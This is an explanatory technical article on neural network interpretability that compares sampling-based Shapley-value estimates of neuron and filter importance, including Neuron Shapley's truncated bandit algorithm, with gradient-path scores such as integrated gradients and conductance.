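# Shapley-value estimates of neuron importance compared with gradient-path scores

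## What it means for a neuron to matter

Neuron importance scores rank the parts of a trained neural network by how much each contributes to the network's behaviour. Engineers use them to choose which parts to delete so that a network runs faster or uses less memory. Researchers use them to find the few parts behind a particular behaviour, such as a biased prediction. Two families of methods compute these scores. Sampling-based Shapley methods, which come from game theory, remove many random combinations of parts and average what each part adds. Gradient-path methods use calculus to score every part at once, without removing anything. Comparing the two requires shared vocabulary and, above all, a definition of "contributes".

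### Units, passes and ablation

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the convolutional layers of an image network, the same small set of weights slides across the whole picture and produces a grid of activations. The neurons that share those weights form a filter, and pruning removes the whole filter. Language models have larger parts, such as attention heads, which move information between words, and experts, which are sub-networks that each process only some of the words. The word "unit" covers neurons, filters, attention heads and experts.

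A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A backward pass starts from a single number at the end, usually the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), and works back through the layers with the chain rule. It gives the derivative of that number with respect to every activation and takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Each derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the final number would change if that activation changed slightly.

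Ablation means removing a unit's information without retraining the network, which requires replacing the unit's activation with another value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes several options. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another, randomly drawn input, and a related method picks that input by hand so that it differs from the original only in the detail under study.

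An importance score depends on the value chosen to replace a unit's activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network. A unit whose activation hovers around 5 on every input carries almost no information about any particular input, yet later layers may rely on the 5. Zero ablation removes both the average and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. Li and Janson similarly distinguish deletion, the loss of the information the unit carried, from spoofing, the harm a misleading replacement value does to later layers. To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement that hurt the network least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using a task in which the model must name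 the person who receives something. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, add that the amount of signal removed by zero and mean ablation varies from prompt to prompt.

Once the replacement for an ablated unit's output is fixed, the value function V(S) is the network's performance with the units in S intact and all others ablated. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat V as a black box that takes in a network and returns a score, which may be accuracy, loss or the disparity between groups of people. They hold each ablated filter at its mean output over a set of validation images and leave all the weights unchanged, because even light retraining for every S would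 take too much computation. If N is the set of all units, V(N) is the performance of the intact network and V(∅) is the performance with every unit ablated. V(∅) is often above zero, since a classifier that guesses among ten equally common classes is right a tenth of the time. Restoring units need not raise V, since a network with fewer units can have higher accuracy, as Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2019) note in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*.

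### Removing one unit at a time

The obvious way to score a unit is to ablate it alone and record the drop in performance, V(N) − V(N without the unit), which is called the leave-one-out score. Scoring every unit takes one evaluation of the intact network plus one per unit. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how Michel and colleagues applied this method in 2019 to the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT and found that most heads contributed very little. Those heads may do nothing useful, or other heads may compensate when any one of them is removed.

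A small invented network shows how badly the leave-one-out score can mislead. It has three units, A, B and C, and works only if C and at least one of A and B are intact. Let V be 1 when the network works and 0 when it fails. Then V is 1 when the intact units are {A, C}, {B, C} or {A, B, C}, and 0 for the other five sets. Removing A leaves {B, C}, which still works, so A's score is 1 − 1 = 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Removing C leaves {A, B}, which fails, so C scores 1. Although A and B each score 0, the network fails if both are removed.

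This happens in real networks too. In the GPT-2 small task just described, three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The backups are hard to find by single ablation. Ranking heads by their single-ablation effect separated the eight from the rest with an AUC of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them instead by how much their effect grew after the first three were removed raised the AUC to 0.941. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient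 and single-ablation effect in the intact network, so no score built from those three quantities can tell them apart.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing one neuron, together with all 11 of its connections, barely changed the score. Yet cutting just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, lowered the score more than cutting any other single connection. When they ablated units in many combinations and computed Shapley values, the same neuron was the most important in the network. These results come from a single tiny network, but its size let them check every neuron and connection.

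Researchers disagree about how a network compensates when a component is ablated. The usual account is that a backup switches on after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the intact network, so removing it ends that opposition. They tested 81 neurons and similar components across four language models, and the contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly as they reduced the main signal. Of those, 52 changed in the opposite direction to the signal. If they are right, some compensating units would look harmful under leave-one-out, whereas a dormant backup would look irrelevant. On both accounts, the main unit's score is too low.

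### Averaging over every context

Gong and colleagues could expose the backups because they already knew which heads to remove first. The Shapley value needs no such knowledge, because it averages a unit's effect over every possible set of other intact units. The change in V when unit i joins an intact set S is its marginal contribution, V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S). For a network of n units, the Shapley value is

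φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The factorials look arbitrary until one thinks about orderings. Start with every unit ablated and restore them one by one, in some order, until the network is whole. Each unit adds something at the moment it comes back. There are n! possible orders, and the first bracket is the fraction of them in which exactly the units of S come back before i. So the same value has a simpler form:

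φᵢ = the average, over all n! orders, of V(units before i, plus i) − V(units before i).

The three-unit network has six orders.

| Order of restoring | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

A gets credit only when it is added after C and before B, which happens in one of the six orders. The subset formula gives the same value, because A adds something only to the set {C}, which has weight 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6. C is still the most important unit, but A and B no longer look useless.

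The leave-one-out score is one term in this average. It is the marginal contribution of a unit that is restored last, and it has a weight of 1/n. Every other size of S has the same total weight, so a network with nine-tenths of its units missing counts as much as one with a tenth missing. Whether that weighting is sensible depends on the purpose. The leave-one-out score is by definition the right one for ablating exactly one unit. Someone who plans to remove many units needs to know about backups, but even then A's score of 1/6 matches no actual ablation, because A's marginal contribution is 0 if B is intact and 1 if B is gone and C is not. In *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020) interpret the Shapley value as the expected increase in loss from pruning a unit on top of a random subset of the others.

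### The four properties

The usual argument for this average is that it is the only one with four particular properties, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) states formally.

Efficiency means that the scores of all units add up to V(N) − V(∅), the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully ablated one. If V is accuracy, a filter with a score of 0.02 accounts for two percentage points. Ghorbani and Zou write the total as V(N), which is exact only when V(∅) is zero. Leave-one-out scores don't always add up to the difference. They happen to add up to 1 in the three-unit network, but in a network of two units where either one is enough, both would score 0 and so account for none of the performance.

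Under the null player property, a unit that never changes V, such as a neuron whose weights are all zero, gets a score of zero, whichever other units are intact. A unit that helps in some contexts and hurts in others can also score zero, because its effects can average out. Symmetry means that two units get equal scores if each adds the same amount to every set that contains neither, as A and B do.

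Additivity means that if the performance measure V is the sum of two measures, each neuron's score is the sum of its scores under the two. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that share a model but may not share patient data. Each hospital can score the neurons on its own patients, and the hospitals can then combine their results into scores for all the patients.

Efficiency holds for accuracy, loss or any other measure, even one that does not rise steadily with the number of units. When the marginal contributions along any single order are added, the intermediate values of V cancel and leave V(N) − V(∅), so the average over orders has the same total. In early work on networks, Adamczewski and Park (*Neuron ranking*, 2019) thought that efficiency fails when accuracy does not rise steadily, and Stier and colleagues had a related worry. The four properties do not establish that deleting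 the top-scoring units does the most damage; that requires experiments.

### From game theory to networks

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to measure what taking part in a game is worth to each player. He derived it from three axioms, which later texts usually present as the four properties above. In a network, the units are the players, and V(S) is what a group S of them can achieve together. Neuroscientists were the first to apply the value to networks. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, from 2005, treats a set of lesion experiments as a cooperative game in which v(S) is the performance when only the elements of S are intact.

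*Optimizing neural network topology using Shapley value* (Leon, 2014) used the Shapley value to prune artificial networks. Its problems were small enough that networks with four or fewer hidden neurons reached accuracies above 0.9. Stier and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in 2018, extended the method to image and text classification, mostly treating the neurons of one hidden layer as the players. Ghorbani and Zou then scored all the filters of a large image network together.

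Exact Shapley values can be calculated for four neurons but not for thousands of filters, because a network with n units has 2ⁿ possible sets of intact units. That is 8 sets for three units and more than a million for twenty. Ancona and colleagues put the limit for exact calculation at about 15 to 20 units. Inception-v3, the image classifier that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its final layer, so the number of possible sets has more than 5,000 digits.

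Computing gradients takes little computation by comparison, since one forward and one backward pass give a number for every unit. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes around the current activations, and ablation is a large change. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two numbers perfectly, using four hidden units of which three are necessary and one is useless. Because the loss is zero on every input, its gradient is zero for all four units, so a score based on that gradient cannot identify the useless one. Shapley values can, and together they account for the full loss of 50 that the network would incur with every unit removed. Four units have only 16 subsets, but a network of realistic size has too many to evaluate, so one has to either sample a tiny share of them or collect gradients at several points, as a technique called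 integrated gradients does.

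## Estimating Shapley values by removing neurons in random order

Permutation sampling estimates each Shapley value by averaging over a random sample of orderings instead of all n! of them. Ghorbani and Zou built their estimator for Inception-v3 on this method, adding two shortcuts that make it practical for thousands of filters.

### One ordering at a time

The basic procedure starts from the intact network and works downwards:

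1. Put the n units in a random order and measure V(N), the performance of the intact network.
2. Ablate the first unit, measure again and record the drop as that unit's sample.
3. Ablate the second unit too, leaving the first one ablated, and record the further drop. Carry on until no unit is intact.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the drops for each unit.

Removing a unit lowers performance by the same amount that restoring it in the reverse order would raise it, so each drop is a marginal contribution. The three-unit network from earlier works only if C and at least one of A and B are intact. Removing A, then B, then C gives drops of 0, 1 and 0, and restoring C, then B, then A gives gains of 0, 1 and 0.

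One ordering therefore gives one sample for every unit. It requires about n evaluations of V, because the measurement after one removal is also the measurement before the next. Sampling the units separately would require two evaluations per unit. The averages satisfy efficiency exactly after any number of orderings, even when the individual scores are still very noisy.

A's sample is 1 in a sixth of the orderings and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is √(1/6 × 5/6), or about 0.37. Averaging m independent samples divides that by √m, giving a standard error of 0.37/√m. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 1,400 orderings, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about 140,000, so each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as much computation. Sampling is unnecessary for a network with only six orderings, but the arithmetic is the same for a large one.

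Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that the errors of such estimates approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, so usable error bars can be computed from the sample itself. They checked this on a four-player game using KernelSHAP, a related estimator that fits a weighted regression to randomly drawn sets. Over 1,000 repetitions at each sample size from 256 to 65,536, the spread of the estimates fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and the theoretical error bars were accurate even at 256.

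The formula for the standard error does not include the number of units, but with more units, each ordering takes more evaluations and the average score is smaller, because the scores sum to a fixed total. Inception-v3 has an accuracy of about 74% and 17,216 filters, so the average filter has a Shapley value of about 0.74/17,216, or 0.000043. An error of 0.001 would hardly matter for A, but it is more than twenty times the score of an average filter.

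Measuring V also adds noise. Ghorbani and Zou set aside 25,000 images for scoring but draw a fresh batch of 128 for each ordering. Their released script *cb_run.py* keeps the same batch from the first removal to the last, so each drop in accuracy compares two networks on the same images. The estimate stays unbiased because accuracy is an average over images and Shapley values are additive. But on 128 images, accuracy moves in steps of 1/128, or 0.0078, which is about 180 times the score of an average filter. The intact network gets about 95 of the 128 right, and destroying it takes thousands of removals. Most removals therefore change the count by at most two images in either direction, so a single sample carries almost no information about an ordinary filter.

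### Stopping once the network has collapsed

Evaluating V after each of the 17,216 removals would waste most of the computation. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from Inception-v3 in 100 random orders and found that losing about 10% of them destroyed its performance. The same happened to SqueezeNet, a smaller image network with 2,976 filters that they had trained to classify faces as male or female, after it lost about a fifth of its filters. Further removals have almost no effect after that point, so the estimator can stop, count the remaining filters' contributions as zero and start on the next ordering. For Inception-v3, this early truncation saves about 90% of the evaluations.

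The exact cut-off is less clear. Ghorbani and Zou list it as 20% accuracy for Inception-v3 and 60% for SqueezeNet, where guessing gets about half the faces right, but elsewhere in the paper they give 10% for Inception-v3. The released script uses 20 percentage points above chance, and it ends the ordering only after six measurements in a row at or below that level, so that a single low measurement does not end it too soon.

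If truncation happens when the network still has 20% accuracy, roughly 0.2 of the original 0.74 accuracy is never credited to any filter. That is only about 0.000012 per filter, but it is more than a quarter of the average score. The estimates are therefore too low on average, though this would distort the ranking only if some filters mattered much more in a badly damaged network than in a mostly intact one.

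The early collapse also changes what the score measures. By definition, the Shapley value gives every size of intact set the same total weight. But if the network is dead in nine-tenths of those sizes, marginal contributions there are close to zero, and nearly all of a filter's score comes from the orderings in which it is among the first tenth to go. Its Shapley value is then roughly

φᵢ ≈ 0.1 × (the average drop from removing i when between 0% and 10% of the other filters are missing).

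For Inception-v3, the score mostly reflects a filter's effect in a nearly intact network, with about 5% of the other filters missing on average. This is because the network fails quickly under mean ablation, not because of truncation. Running every ordering to the end would give nearly the same numbers. A less disruptive replacement value, such as the optimal constants that Li and Janson found for GPT-2, might keep the network working for longer, so that the average would include more cases where many filters are missing.

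This weakens the main argument for Shapley values over leave-one-out scores, which is that they reveal backups. Suppose filters A and B are interchangeable, and accuracy falls only when both are removed. A gets credit if B is removed first and both are removed before the network collapses. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × ½, or one ordering in 200. A filter that does equally important work without a backup gets credit in one ordering in ten, so A's score is a twentieth of that filter's. In the three-unit network, which never collapses early, A's score was a quarter of C's. With two backups instead of one, A gets credit in only one ordering in 3,000. Its score is still above the zero that leave-one-out would give it, but detecting the difference takes a great many orderings.

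### Sampling only the undecided units

Truncation reduces the computation needed for each ordering. The second shortcut reduces the number of samples. Users often want only a list of the most important units, so a filter that is clearly inside or outside the top 100 needs no further measurement.

This turns the estimation into what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each pull of a lever gives one random payout, and the gambler wants to find the best machines in as few pulls as possible. Here each unit is a machine, a pull is one sampled marginal contribution, and the average payout is the Shapley value. Ghorbani and Zou call their algorithm Truncated Multi Armed Bandit Shapley, or TMAB-Shapley. The user chooses the number of top units k, a failure probability δ, a tolerance ε and the truncation level.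 The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Mark every unit as undecided, and set its running mean and variance to zero.
2. Draw a random ordering and measure V(N).
3. Remove the units in that order, recording the drop for each undecided one. Once performance is below the truncation level, record zero for the rest without measuring.
4. Update the running mean and variance of each unit that received a sample.
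5. Put a confidence interval around each unit's mean.
6. Find the k-th largest mean. Keep a unit undecided only if this value lies inside the unit's interval after trimming ε from both ends.
7. Stop if no unit is undecided. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein bound. After tᵢ samples of unit i with measured variance sᵢ², the true value lies within

cᵢ = √( 2 ln(2/δ) sᵢ² / tᵢ ) + (7R/3) × ln(2/δ) / (tᵢ − 1)

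of the running mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the usual square-root error, based on the variance seen so far. The second is insurance against rare, large drops that the sample may have missed, and it depends on R, the width of the range in which a drop can fall. Ghorbani and Zou set R to 1 for every filter, on the grounds that removing one filter cannot change accuracy by more than 100 percentage points. Strictly, a drop can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so R should be 2, which would double the second term.

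The second released script, *cb_aggregate.py*, also offers Hoeffding's bound, R√(ln(2/δ)/(2tᵢ)), which is simpler but much worse. It ignores the measured variance, and with δ = 0.1, shrinking it to 0.0001 would take about 150 million samples per filter.

In practice many machines share the work. As Ghorbani and Zou explain in their instructions for the code, any number of copies of the first script can process orderings in parallel while the second script pools the results and updates the list of undecided filters. The copies still remove the decided filters, because the measured contribution of a later filter depends on which filters are already gone, but they skip the measurements for the decided ones. Skipping them adds a little computation elsewhere. If an undecided filter comes after a decided one, the script has to evaluate V twice, before and after removing the undecided filter, instead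 of once.

Ghorbani and Zou compared TMAB-Shapley with plain Monte Carlo sampling on SqueezeNet, using a tolerance of 0.0001 for both. Plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. TMAB-Shapley needed 8.7% as many on average, with fewer than 10,000 for most filters and far more for a small group whose values were close to the 100th-ranked value. They describe this as about 11 times fewer forward passes. Since a sample can require two evaluations, the actual reduction could be as low as about sixfold, in addition to the reduction from truncation.

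The scores from the two methods agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.988 and an R² of 0.975, even though the algorithm aims only to find the top 100 filters. Part of the explanation is that the second term of the bound is still about 0.007 after 1,000 samples. The 100th filter can hardly score that much, because 100 filters at 0.007 would together exceed SqueezeNet's whole margin over guessing. The algorithm therefore has to take more than 1,000 samples for almost every filter, even the lowest-ranked, before it can drop that filter.

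A NeurIPS reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper objected that the algorithm had no theoretical guarantee of beating plain sampling, and that it was unclear whether the loop always ends. It does end if the tolerance ε is positive. Every undecided unit gets a new sample in each round, and once its cᵢ has shrunk to ε, trimming ε from both ends leaves no interval for the k-th value to fall into. This does not establish how many rounds the loop needs.

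### 70,000 samples or 3,000

The stopping rule is hardest to satisfy for the k-th unit itself. Its own mean is the value that all the others are compared with, so it always sits at the centre of its interval, and it becomes decided only when cᵢ is no larger than ε. With R = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the second term alone requires

(7/3) × ln(20) / (tᵢ − 1) ≤ 0.0001, and so tᵢ ≥ about 70,000.

The measured variance increases this figure. In one passage, Ghorbani and Zou give δ as 0.05 instead of 0.1, which raises the figure to about 86,000. Either number is consistent with the SqueezeNet test, where plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter.

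Neither fits the Inception-v3 run. Each ordering gives a filter at most one sample, so the run should have needed at least 70,000 orderings, but Ghorbani and Zou report 3,000 iterations. After 3,000 samples, the second term is still 0.0023, which is 23 times the tolerance and more than 50 times the average filter's score.

Neither the paper nor the released code contains an explanation, although the code uses a different stopping rule. The script sets δ to 0.2 and uses no tolerance. It compares every filter with the 101st-largest mean and stops when only one filter is undecided. With these settings, the second term after 3,000 samples is 0.0018. To stop at that point, the 101st filter would have to differ from both neighbours in the ranking by at least 0.0018, which is hard to believe when the average score is 0.000043. Without a tolerance, the loop might never end if two filters near the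 boundary had equal values.

The iteration count may be a misprint, since the paper's number of forward passes fits 30,000 iterations better. But 30,000 is also well short of 70,000. Someone may have stopped the run by hand once the top of the list looked stable. Whatever the explanation, the confidence bound does not justify the Inception ranking at the stated settings.

The ranking could still be right despite this. Ghorbani and Zou call the bound pessimistic, and it is pessimistic mostly because R is set to 1. That value allows for removing a single filter to wipe out all of the network's accuracy, but typical drops are around a hundredth of that. If we knew that no single removal could shift accuracy by more than 10 points, the second term would require only about 7,000 samples.

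Even under less pessimistic assumptions, most of the ranking would be unresolved. Suppose that removing an ordinary filter changes the result on one image in the batch half of the time while the network still works, and never after it stops working. The standard deviation of the filter's samples is then about 0.0017, and after 3,000 samples its standard error is 0.00003. That is about three-quarters of the average filter's score, so sampling noise would largely decide the order of two ordinary filters. A filter with a score of 0.005 would stand out easily, though it probably has a larger variance too.

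The tolerance leads to the same conclusion. The average filter in Inception-v3 scores 0.000043, less than half of the 0.0001 that the algorithm treats as a tie. A run that met the stopping rule would separate the top 100 filters from the rest, except for near-ties at the boundary, but would not guarantee the order of the other 17,000. The close match on SqueezeNet may not hold for Inception-v3, because SqueezeNet has about a sixth as many filters and its average score is higher, between about 0.00013 and 0.0002 depending on which sex the fully ablated network predicts. This matters for pruning, because deleting the least important filters requires an accurate ranking at the bottom.

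### Pairing an ordering with its reverse

Later estimators try to reduce the error for a given number of evaluations. One of the simplest methods is antithetic sampling, which follows each random ordering with its reverse. A unit removed early in one ordering is removed late in the other, so if its effect depends on how much of the network is left, the errors from the two orderings tend to cancel.

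Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if no interaction involves more than two units, a single ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley values of all n units. In this case, the value function can be written as a sum of individual effects aᵢ and pairwise effects bᵢⱼ, where bᵢⱼ counts only when i and j are both intact. Adding unit i to a set S then adds aᵢ plus the sum of bᵢⱼ over the units j already in S. Any other unit j comes before i in exactly one of the two orderings, so each bᵢⱼ enters once, and the average over the two orderings is aᵢ plus half the sum of all the bᵢⱼ. Since every ordering and its reverse give this same average, it must be the Shapley value.

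The three-unit network fails this condition, because whether A matters depends on both B and C. Restoring the units in the order A, B, C gives C all the credit, and the reverse order gives it all to B. The average is 0 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/2 for C, while the true values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. An accurate estimate needs more pairs, as with ordinary sampling.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, applied antithetic sampling to neurons. They prune Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a function on each connection instead of a single weight, and they score one layer at a time from the bottom up. For layers with fewer than eight neurons they compute exact values, and for wider ones they average over orderings paired with their reverses. Citing earlier work, they argue that the paired estimate is unbiased and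 has lower variance, especially with few samples. Their simulated tests don't measure the reduction in variance for neurons, because the networks in those tests have only five hidden neurons and their values are computed exactly.

Pairing each ordering with its reverse would probably help little for a network like Inception-v3. A filter in the first tenth of one ordering is in the last tenth of the reverse, where the network has already stopped working and the filter's sample is zero. At best, when removing the filter always causes the same drop while the network still works, pairing reduces the variance by one-ninth compared with two independent orderings. The reduction is smaller if the drop depends on which other filters remain. Networks that degrade gradually should benefit more.

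### Finding the top k with fewer evaluations

Other researchers have worked on the bandit side of the problem. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, in *Identifying Top-k Players in Cooperative Games via Shapley Bandits*, made the link to bandit theory explicit in 2021 and derived how much sampling a guarantee requires. Suppose the k-th and next-largest Shapley values differ by at least g, and marginal contributions have a range of at most r. Sampling all n units equally then finds the right k with probability at least 1 − δ after

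(4nr²/g²) × ln(2n/δ)

evaluations. The gap enters as a square, so halving it makes the work four times greater. For 17,216 filters with r = 1, g = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 9 × 10¹³ evaluations. It is a worst-case figure, but it shows why a guarantee for a large network needs either a wide gap or a better use of the measured variance. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which concerns the selection of text passages instead of neurons, has a similar theorem for sampled orderings, in which the gap at the boundary also sets the number required.

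Kolpaczki and colleagues' own algorithm, Border Uncertainty Sampling, focuses on units near the boundary between the top k and the rest. It takes the midpoint between the k-th and next-largest estimates, multiplies each unit's distance from that midpoint by the number of samples it already has, and samples the unit with the smallest product. In tests on artificial games with up to 100 players, it beat uniform sampling and two established bandit algorithms. The margin was clear when marginal contributions came from fixed normal distributions and narrower in games with built-in interactions. The algorithm has no theoretical guarantee, and each sample requires two evaluations because it draws a new set every time.

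Kariyappa, Tsepenekas and colleagues (2024), in *SHAP@k*, added a guarantee. They wanted to explain why a model had rejected a loan application, for which a lender must name up to four main reasons, so the players were input features. After each round, they sample only the feature in the current top k with the lowest lower bound and the feature outside it with the highest upper bound. They stop when the two intervals overlap by no more than the tolerance. On four credit datasets with 11 to 61 features, this needed between 14.8 and 40 times fewer evaluations than sampling until every interval was narrow. On the largest, the number fell from about 2.08 million to 52,000.

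Kariyappa and colleagues also handle the failure probability more carefully than TMAB-Shapley, dividing δ by the number of features so that the guarantee covers the whole selection. A 0.1 probability of a wrong interval is reasonable for one unit, but with 17,216 units it could allow about 1,700 wrong intervals. Dividing δ in the same way for Inception-v3 would raise the 70,000 samples calculated above to about 300,000. Their own intervals avoid the second Bernstein term by assuming that the averages are normally distributed. This greatly reduces the number of samples needed, but it is risky for a unit with backups, which might score zero in hundreds of orderings before its first large drop.

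Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, started from the observation that a ranking depends on differences between scores. If Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the samples for two units from the same round, then

Var(Xᵢ − Xⱼ) = Var(Xᵢ) + Var(Xⱼ) − 2 Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

Samples that rise and fall together therefore make it easier to tell which unit is better, even if each score is as noisy as before. Their method, Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling, measures all the units against one shared set. It picks a set size from 0 to n at random, draws a random set S of that size and computes V(S with i) − V(S without i) for each unit i. One of the two terms is always V(S), so n + 1 evaluations give n samples, almost as many per evaluation as an ordering gives. The average of each unit's samples is still its Shapley value.

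In the three-unit network, A and B can never both get credit in a single ordering, because only the first of them to join C gets the network working. Their samples are therefore negatively correlated, and the variance of the difference between them is 1/3. With a shared set, drawing {C} gives credit to both, since adding either one makes the network work. The correlation becomes positive and the variance of the difference falls to 1/6. Each score is as noisy as before, but comparing A with B to the same precision takes half as many rounds.

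In tests on games with 10 to 20 players, Kolpaczki and colleagues' results matched this prediction. Their shared-set method had almost the same average error in the scores as ordinary sampling of orderings, but it was significantly better at finding the top k. They then combined it with the two-feature selection rule of *SHAP@k* and counted the evaluations each version needed before it could stop with a guarantee.

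| Game | Players | Orderings with two-feature rule | Shared sets with two-feature rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, whole model | 20 | 21,939 | 16,437 | 25% |
| Bank marketing, whole model | 16 | 15,124 | 12,000 | 21% |
| Wine, whole model | 13 | 34,953 | 29,913 | 14% |
| ImageNet, single predictions | 14 | 135,851 | 108,267 | 20% |
| Film review sentiment, single predictions | 14 | 626,346 | 568,261 | 9% |

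The reduction ranged from 9% to 25% across all ten games. The smallest reduction, on film reviews, is well within the noise because difficulty varied so much between reviews. Concentrating on the boundary mattered more than sharing sets. Without the selection rule, the shared-set method needed 2.6 to 5.9 times as many evaluations.

The largest game in these tests had 20 players, while Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, so it is unclear how much of this would carry over. With set sizes drawn evenly from 0 to n, about nine in ten random sets would leave Inception-v3 unable to function. An estimator could detect this with a single evaluation of V(S), skip the round, and focus on the sets that leave the network working. Each useful sample would then take about as much computation as it does with truncated orderings, and the samples would still be comparable across filters. That makes the method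 a plausible replacement for the sampling step in TMAB-Shapley.

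## Scoring every neuron with gradients along a path

Gradient-path methods move the network's input in small steps from a baseline to its actual value. At each step, the gradient gives the rate at which the output responds to each unit, and a unit's score is the sum of those responses. Researchers first used these methods to score input pixels or words, and the chain rule extends them to hidden units.

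### From inputs to hidden units

The simplest gradient score for an input is its value times its gradient. In a linear network, this is exactly what the input adds to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how it fails in a non-linear one. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit for the change, a problem called saturation.

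Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole route from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. For an image the baseline is usually a black picture, and the route is a straight line along which the picture gradually brightens. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second half. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct score of 1.

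The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness and corresponds to the efficiency property of Shapley values. In practice, one averages the gradient over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300.

Other routes from the baseline to the input also give complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line on the grounds that no other single route always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, they prove uniqueness under several other sets of axioms.

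Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. Take a layer with units y₁, y₂ and so on, through which all information has to pass. By the chain rule,

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂yⱼ × ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ.

Substituting this into the formula for IGᵢ splits the score of input i into one part for each hidden unit. The conductance of a unit y is the sum of its parts over all the inputs:

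Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα.

A filter's conductance is the sum of its neurons' conductances. The individual values show which pixels the filter's contribution comes from. In an image classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues found one filter that responded to glare and another that responded to red regions, each across pictures of quite different objects.

Conductance inherits completeness, so the scores within each layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), whereas Neuron Shapley divides one total among all the filters in the network. The conductance scores add up this way only if nothing bypasses the layer. In a language model, information can skip a block of neurons through a direct connection, and the conductances of those neurons then add up only to the part of the change that passes through them.

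### One backward pass per step

Computing conductance directly from its formula requires the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input, which would take a separate backward pass from each hidden unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their implementation scaled badly, and they limited their main ablation test to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the difficulty in three steps:

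1. On a straight route, input i changes at the constant rate dxᵢ/dα = xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so this derivative can replace the difference in the formula.
2. Moving the sum over inputs inside the integral gives ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × [ Σᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dα ] dα.
3. By the chain rule, the expression in square brackets is dy/dα, the rate at which the unit's own activation changes along the route.

The result is

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα.

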